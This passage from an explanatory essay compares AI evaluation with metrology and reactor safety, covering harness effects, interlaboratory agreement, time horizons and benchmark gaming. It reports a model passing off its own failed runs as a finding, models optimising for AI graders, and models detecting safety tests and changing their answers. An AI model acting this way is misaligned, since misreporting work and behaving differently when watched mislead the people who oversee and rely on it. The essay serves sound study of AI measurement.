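| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 440 years |

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version. That supported the claim of one failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence. It would have given little support to a claim of one in 10,000, because software that fails that often has a 61% chance of getting through 5,000 demands without a failure.

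Several features of a reactor made the test possible. Engineers know most of the events that call for a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and can simulate how temperatures and pressures change after each one. The right response is nearly always to shut down, so a computer can mark the result. The system also resets after every shutdown, so one test does not affect the next. Even so, the engineers did not test the whole system, because they could obtain only part of the equipment.

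The result also depends on simulating each kind of emergency in proportion to how often it really occurs. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example in which 3,000 failure-free tests support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure in an emergency is at most one in 1,000. Only six of the tests cover a kind of emergency that the engineers expect to make up 0.2% of the total. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the tests support only a claim of one in 25. Another 300 tests of that kind would have kept the claim close to one in 450. A relatively small number of extra tests can protect against a wrong guess about frequencies, provided the engineers have thought of the emergency.

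Besides the tests, the regulator wanted evidence that the developers had followed recognised standards, that independent specialists had checked the code, and that every feature could be traced to a requirement. Welbourne puts the effort at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. Littlewood and colleagues complain that this was very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator finally accepted. The reactor began supplying electricity in 1995.

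So the tests supported the figure of one in 1,000, and the regulator's examination gave some reason to think that the software was better than that. The figure of one in ten million for both systems together still depended on an argument that they would not fail for the same reason, which was fairly strong because the backup was simple and used a different technology. Canada's Darlington plant had two computer-based systems, and the claim for them was bolder. Welbourne understands that each was claimed to fail once in 10,000 demands, independently of the other. Tests there produced about 10,000 successful shutdowns. For a single system, that many would support a figure of one in 10,000 with only 63% confidence, and they would provide very little evidence about independence.

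British regulators have not become much more confident since. ONR, the inspectorate's successor, describes computer-based safety systems in its guidance as inherently complex and "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment". Research for ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. For the UK EPR reactor design, ONR asked the designers to justify the reliability figures for the protection systems separately and in combination. Statistical testing was again part of the evidence.

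Sizewell B is the best example in these industries of using a calculated number together with a measured one. Engineers used the risk assessment to work out how reliable the software had to be, then added a simple backup, which lowered the requirement to a level they could test. AI developers could try the same approach where an AI system has a narrow job and a safe way to stop. The 1998 study group advised against using neural networks in systems that need high integrity, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. That advice would apply to putting the AI in the protection system itself.

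Some researchers want to apply the nuclear method to general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions two proposals from 2025 that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree for chatbot misuse is easy to draw. It might start with a request for help with a weapon and branch on whether the model refuses, whether a filter blocks the request and whether the attacker can use the answer. Testers can measure how often the filter misses requests from a known set. But they have nothing like the records of power cuts from which to estimate how often a capable attacker will try. The wording an attacker chooses to get past the model's refusal may also get past the filter.

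## Whether different testers get the same result for an AI system

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, with higher scores for using fewer moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists the 100% in its *Results*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's lower figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both scores came from the same organisation, whereas metrologists compared Marie Curie's radium with samples from Vienna to see whether two laboratories would agree.

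The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls what the model remembers from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the previous version of the model.

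| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort would seem to matter a great deal to a tester who used only the standard harness, but hardly at all to one who used only the adapter.

The harness can change which model scores higher. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with the adapter, about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so there it leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points.

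ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI argues for the second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually its oldest moves too. Two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but somebody who wants to know what its products can do should probably test them with those settings.

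According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings open to all customers but rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark. As with the steel rod at 20 °C and 23 °C, the two harnesses define different measurands, so comparing a result from one with a result from the other is misleading. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% gives an apparent gain of 92 points, but the gain with ARC Prize's own harness was 55 points.

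### What testers do differently

Testers also choose the wording of the prompt, the model's tools and computation limit, who grades the answers and how often to repeat each task. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied several of these one at a time. They gave two models hacking tasks from the benchmarks Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79), and normally allowed ten attempts at each task.

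The choice of benchmark mattered most, and most of the changes had little effect. Neither adding instructions to the prompt nor removing individual tools made a significant difference. One model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the budget barely helped, since the model mostly used the extra tokens on unproductive approaches. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate and left the other's about the same.

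This is reassuring for hacking puzzles, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a setting can also triple a score. Testers can't assume that a choice is harmless until they have tried the alternatives on the same test.

Chance also makes results differ. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one of the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of those 45, a laboratory that tried every task once would get a score with a standard uncertainty of about 4 percentage points. Five attempts per task would reduce this to about 2 points. In the actual data, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

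### Joint tests by national institutes

The nearest thing in AI to an interlaboratory comparison is a series of joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are public institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In the first test, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

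| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint checks | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | – | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | – | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes had agreed on the general method for GSM8K, and Singapore and the United States used the same worked examples in their prompts. The institutes found the cause of the gap only by sharing code and reading each other's transcripts. Their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long it let the model write. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's result rose by more than six points.

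The stated uncertainties did not indicate such a problem. They match the usual formula for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which describes how much a score would vary with a different sample of questions. But the institutes all asked the same questions, so that variation can't explain why their results differed.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. The three results have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. For a reader who doesn't know how a laboratory wrote its prompt, a score of 82.7 is therefore much less certain than ± 0.3.

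Later exercises added languages and AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In the second exercise, reviewers found room for disagreement about answers even within one language, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*. In the third, Singapore ran the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and members then graded the agents' behaviour in nine languages, so the exercise compared graders more than laboratories.

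Seah and colleagues found that one AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed them for partly complying, while some AI judges passed them because they had not finished the task.

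The closest comparison of whole laboratories so far is between institutes in Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund without revealing internal notes about the customer. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times with the same three models. A run counted as fully correct and safe only if it met all of the task's criteria.

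| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within 5 points. With about 60 runs on each side, each difference has a standard uncertainty of 7 to 9 points from chance alone, so this agreement is as close as could be expected, but real gaps of 10 points could still go undetected. Model B's 23-point gap on the Singaporean tasks is hard to attribute to chance. Both institutes found the model safe in nearly every run, so they disagreed about how often it did the job correctly. They had deliberately left several parts of their software different, including how the agent talked to a simulated customer, and the comparison can't show which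 part caused the gap.

Testers can also agree on the combined score but disagree about its components. On the Korean tasks, Singapore found model C fully correct in 65% of runs and Korea in 50%, though their combined scores were within a point of each other. The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run. Singapore allowed 60 steps and left out 17 runs that had not finished by then, while Korea allowed 150 messages and left out no runs. If Singapore had counted its unfinished runs as failures, model B's score on the Korean tasks would have been 33.3% instead of 36.4%.

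Both institutes used the same AI model as the judge, so a bias in its grading would have affected both results equally. English hospitals made this mistake when they compared their blood tests only with those from identical machines. To guard against it, Baek and colleagues had people check 36 runs at each institute. The checkers agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea, probably because the criteria were specific, such as whether an email contained an API key (a software password). But a single criterion can decide whether a run is fully correct and safe, so the 18 judgements that the Korean checkers disputed could have affected up to half of their 36 runs.

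### Two meanings of accuracy

Even laboratories that use identical software need to agree on what their error bars cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and *generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

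Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model always answers 60 of them correctly, always fails 20, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time, so its score averages 70%. If a laboratory repeats the test with the same questions, only those last 20 make the score vary. If it wants to estimate the model's accuracy on all similar questions, it must also allow for the chance that these 100 are easier or harder than average.

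| Times each question is asked | 95% range, these 100 questions | 95% range, all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.4 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 10 | ± 1.4 points | ± 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | ± 0.1 points | ± 7.8 points |

Repeating the test soon makes the first range very narrow but hardly affects the second, which shrinks only if the laboratory adds more questions. Two laboratories that each drew their own 100 questions could easily get scores 6 points apart for the same model without either making a mistake.

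Keller and colleagues recommend estimating the second quantity with a *generalised linear mixed model*. Like the Rasch model, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and it treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. When a laboratory asks each question several times, the method can separate differences between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. In the example, differences between questions account for 76% of the variance and inconsistency for the other 24%.

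They applied this to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, says that the mixed model and a plain average gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed model's error bars were narrower. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer who read only the fixed-question result might pay more for a model that is no better on new questions.

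The breakdown of the variance also shows how to improve a test. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting faulty logic. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to another. A laboratory can therefore make the table result more precise by adding questions, while repeating the existing questions would help more on the logic task.

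The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions, including that the test questions represent the wider population. That assumption is often doubtful, because the people who write a benchmark rarely draw its questions at random. The error bars also leave out variation from prompts, harnesses and graders, which caused the largest gaps between the institutes. Related methods could include it. Seah and colleagues used *HiBayES* (2025), a statistical framework for small samples, to estimate the effects of prompts, tools and temperature. An analyst could add a term for the laboratory in the same way, but two or three laboratories are too few to estimate it well.

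### Human hours as a scale

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared, so researchers have tried to build common scales. The best known is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that it isn't how long a model can work unsupervised, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people.

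METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks of known length and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model passes eight of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours, which is halfway between one and 16 on a logarithmic scale. If it passes three of the 16-hour tasks instead of two, the horizon rises to 5.6 hours, and if it passes four, to 8.5 hours.

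The scale is attractive because it uses hours, which are traceable and which everybody understands. But the time a task takes depends on which people METR asks and how familiar they are with the work. The error bars are also very wide. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes much of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks, of which there were only about 230. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025.

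Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves. A reply from METR's side to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that all the models face the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon. The old reference for HbA1c was similarly wrong by a steady amount. The trend also seems fairly robust. When METR revised its tasks, it didn't retest the oldest models, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that combining those models' old results with the new ones gave the same doubling time as before, about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

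The horizon for a higher success rate is less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, argues that METR's horizons for 80% success are wrong by a factor of about ten, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and METR's curve doesn't account for this. An engineer who needs a reliable system would care more about the horizon for 80% success than for 50%, and still more about the horizon for 99.9%.

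The method becomes unreliable when models pass most of the longest tasks. If a model passes nine of ten one-hour tasks and six of ten 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at 30 hours, which is longer than any task in the test. Passing one more 16-hour task would raise the horizon to 91 hours. METR called results above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, none of which took more than 30 hours.

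METR then introduced harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The scale can extend to stronger models only if someone keeps paying for longer tasks. At the reported rate, horizons would pass 100 hours by the summer of 2027, and timing three people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 15,000 hours of skilled work, or more than seven person-years.

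### A scale built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, needs no human timings. Epoch collects models' scores on many benchmarks and fits a Rasch-type model with an added sharpness parameter, treating each benchmark as a single item. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be placed on one scale, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169.

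An index of this kind can keep measuring AI as it improves, as long as new, harder benchmarks overlap with old ones. Its estimates become less reliable as scores approach 100%. In the index's model, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes about 18 times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 51%, so a small grading error near the top can shift the estimate a lot. A score of 100% gives only a lower limit on ability. The estimate also depends on the harness, since GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, would imply very different abilities.

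The result also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch warns that other skills may not have improved as quickly. Unusual skill at programming could therefore raise a model's score on an index by more than a buyer with other needs would notice. Two models that tie on Epoch's index differ by 17 points on work that Epoch graded by hand.

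Each scale relies on one organisation to maintain it. An outsider could recalculate Epoch's index from published scores, but the result would include any errors in those scores. To check a time horizon independently, another laboratory would have to run the tasks with its own software and time its own group of people on them.

### Which links of the chain exist

The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them and should state their uncertainty. They haven't settled how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark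 Evaluations*.

Some laboratories also calibrate their AI graders against people, and they can calculate the uncertainty from questions and repeated runs. The main weakness is the lack of a known value to check results against. When Singapore and Korea disagreed about model B, neither had such a value to show whose software was at fault. In the trials of reactor inspections, the organisers could check the results by cutting up the steel.

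An open model could partly fill this gap, because any laboratory can download an identical copy and keep it unchanged. Based on the joint test, Llama 3.1 405B should score about 95% or 96% on GSM8K, so a laboratory that got 90% would know that its software probably had a fault. The expected score is only an agreed value, like the average that the delegates in Washington adopted for the ohm, and it applies to one easy test. Closed models are less suitable because their developers can change or withdraw them.

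Safety tests would need similar reference cases for agents and dangerous requests, and laboratories would have to keep these secret from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets. But a second laboratory can't check the results on the same questions unless NIST shares those questions with it.

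## Whether AI test scores predict behaviour in use

Two laboratories can get the same score for an AI assistant and both be wrong about how it will behave with real customers. A test result has external validity to the degree that it holds outside the test. An assistant might pass an honesty test with good construct validity and still mislead buyers in the long, rambling conversations that the test left out. Checking external validity requires comparing scores with what happens in use, as the diabetes trial did for HbA1c. AI testers seldom have records of what happens in use, so they mostly compare one test with another that is closer to real work.

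### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) cover only known risks, using triggers prepared in advance, such as fixed prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new versions of a familiar failure, for example by having a program rewrite a prompt until it works. Five cover problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely included in safety tests, such as poor performance on inputs unlike the training data. Only two look for failures that nobody had predicted.

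A good score on known risks is weak evidence about other risks, much as good data on diesel generators did not help against the tsunami at Fukushima. Only 34% of the benchmarks had documentation of what they failed to cover.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. An assistant that is rude in five replies out of 100 would get the same score as one that recommends a lethal dose in five out of 100. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those (7% of all the benchmarks) justify the levels in a way that a risk manager could defend, for instance by citing an industry standard. The other 22 use their authors' own judgement or labels from an AI model, or give no reason. The review covers published benchmarks, and companies may test more thoroughly in private.

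### Weighting failures by how often they arise

A model that refuses 85% of dangerous requests of one kind may cause more trouble than a model that refuses 50% of another, if people make the first kind of request far more often. The review therefore proposes a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

It applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using refusal rates from a benchmark and shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four published results do not follow from the formula.

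| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Published result, per million queries | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,000 |

For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The published results would be correct if the two shares, 0.0079 and 0.0593, were reversed, so somebody probably swapped them. If the shares in the table are correct, the model answers about six times as many requests for sexual content as for violence. According to the published results, it answers almost ten times as many for violence, so a developer who trusted them would improve the wrong filter first. Readers can find the mistake only because the paper prints its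 formula and inputs, which is a good reason to document measurements.

The corrected figures still rest on some doubtful assumptions. The formula counts every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and it is accurate only if real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the benchmark. A determined attacker will reword a request until the model answers, and ordinary chat logs contain few such attempts. The formula also leaves out severity. On these figures, replies about self-harm would matter more than replies with sexual content only if each did over 800 times as much damage, which may well be true but which no benchmark can establish.

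Even so, the principle is sound. The engineers at Sizewell B likewise had to simulate each kind of emergency in proportion to how often they expected it.

### Reliability borrowed from older industries

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at what aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control demand of a reliable system. They settled on four properties and defined twelve metrics for them:

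- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how much of its success rate survives a reworded instruction, a rearranged database or a failed tool.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense, combines how often it breaks a rule with how bad the consequences are.

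The score for outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate over several runs of a task. A task that the agent completes 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64, and one it completes half the time scores 0. A task it always fails scores 1, because the outcome is the same every time.

The formula can give different scores to agents with the same accuracy. For example, two agents might both succeed 70% of the time. One always completes the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 70% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is 0.16. A company could use the first agent by not giving it the three tasks it fails, but the second could fail at any task.

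The score also depends on the number of runs. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, the score should be 0, but chance pushes the observed rate away from one half and raises the expected score to 1 divided by the number of runs. The Princeton team used five runs, so such a task would score 0.2 on average. A laboratory that ran the same agent twenty times would get an average of 0.05, so the two teams couldn't compare their results without a correction.

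Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little, and the main developers' models all did about equally well. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier round with 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and late 2025. The agents often coped well when a tool stopped responding, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Models have advanced a lot since late 2025, so these results may be out of date.

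Mistakes in a benchmark distort some of these metrics more than others. The main predictability score subtracts a penalty equal to the squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 95% confident and right incurs a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025. If the answer key wrongly marks the task as failed, the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90, which is 361 times as large. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better. Such errors may be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed". The other four came with too little information for a verdict.

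Even with better answer keys, the safety score would hide rare disasters. It multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that wipes a customer database in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averaging hides rare disasters, but multiplying rate by severity hides them too, so readers need to see the violations themselves.

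All twelve metrics come from benchmark tasks. They describe an agent more fully than accuracy does, and buyers have good reason to want them, but someone still has to show that agents with better scores cause fewer accidents in use.

### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI has compared its index of benchmark results with how models perform on actual work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task. Epoch graded the results against the requirements for its staff.

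Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. An employee who submitted that would have to redo the work, however good the rest was.

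In the next round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

| Round | Model | Epoch's index | Graded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
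| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

In October the models differed by three points on the index but not in their performance on the work tasks, while in November they differed on the work tasks but not on the index. Between the rounds, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index, but its average on the work tasks did not rise, if Epoch kept the tasks and the grading the same.

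Eleven tasks is a small sample. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard uncertainty of 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to come from chance, but its true size could be anywhere from a few points to about 30. The tasks also all come from one employer, which has its own preferences about charts.

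The two models rank in the opposite order on another test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Both tests may be right about their own tasks. If so, a law firm and a research group could have good reasons to buy different models, and neither could tell from an index which one to buy.

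Projects that a client would have to accept are a harder test. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI agents' work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good in 15.8% of projects. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out, so scores have risen here too, but from a much lower starting point. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the tasks in this test and others like it are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore suggest that people can delegate more of their work to AI, but would not show that AI can do whole jobs.

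### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the usual version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Benchmarks easily become targets because developers advertise their scores.

This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. Each score is the version's real quality plus a quirk, such as a style of answer that happens to suit the test, and both vary between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the winner will score about 10.6 points above the mean, but only half of that lead will be real quality. The rest will come from the quirk, which won't benefit customers. The test was a fair guide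 to any one version before the developer used it to choose between them.

Training strengthens the effect, because the developer can push a model towards whatever the grader rewards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it would help explain why a model does better on benchmarks than with Epoch's human graders.

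Testers can look for the effect by writing new questions and keeping them private. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, did this for GDPval, OpenAI's public test of professional tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
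| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower every score but would not by itself easily explain why Claude Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the new ones. The freelance results are consistent with the new order, since Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. Anyone choosing between these two by their public scores would probably have picked the worse one. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate, but the freelance results come from a different organisation.

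### Cars and models that recognise a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect a test, and ran the emissions controls fully only during one. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

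AI models increasingly recognise tests too. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a news report, OpenAI says its newer models can often detect a test. They may then give the answer an evaluator expects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

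The 96% does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. It also doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real use, since it might be just as suspicious of real users. A test's accuracy can depend on how often the model suspects a test in real use. For example, a system might do something harmful in 2% of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the testers will measure a rate of 0.08%. That is also the real rate if the system is just as suspicious in real use, but if it is never suspicious there, the real rate is 2%, or 25 times what the testers measured.

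Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests and lower emissions during them, and investigators could eventually examine that software. An AI model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A model that has learned a great deal about AI can recognise an artificial situation, and training on test-like tasks may reward it for behaving well in such situations.

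### Why calibration cannot correct the result

Measuring an object often disturbs it slightly. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea, for example, but a physicist can calculate by how much and correct the reading, because the tea does not respond to the fact that it is being measured.

The laboratory instruments that tested Volkswagen's cars correctly measured what came out of the exhaust, so better calibration would have given the same misleading result with a smaller uncertainty. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly kept within it. Regulators could not have corrected the laboratory results with a single multiplier, because one that was roughly right for the Jetta, such as 25, would have been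 quite wrong for the BMW.

Calibrating a test requires known values to compare its scores with. For a system that recognises tests, these values would have to describe how it behaves when it does not detect a test, and a laboratory can't obtain them by running more tests that the system also recognises. Even if the laboratory learned the right correction from a model's record in use, that correction might not work for the next version, which could be better at spotting tests or respond to them differently. This limits the argument for putting measurement standards first, because a metrology institute could not supply the missing values.

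### Checking behaviour outside the test

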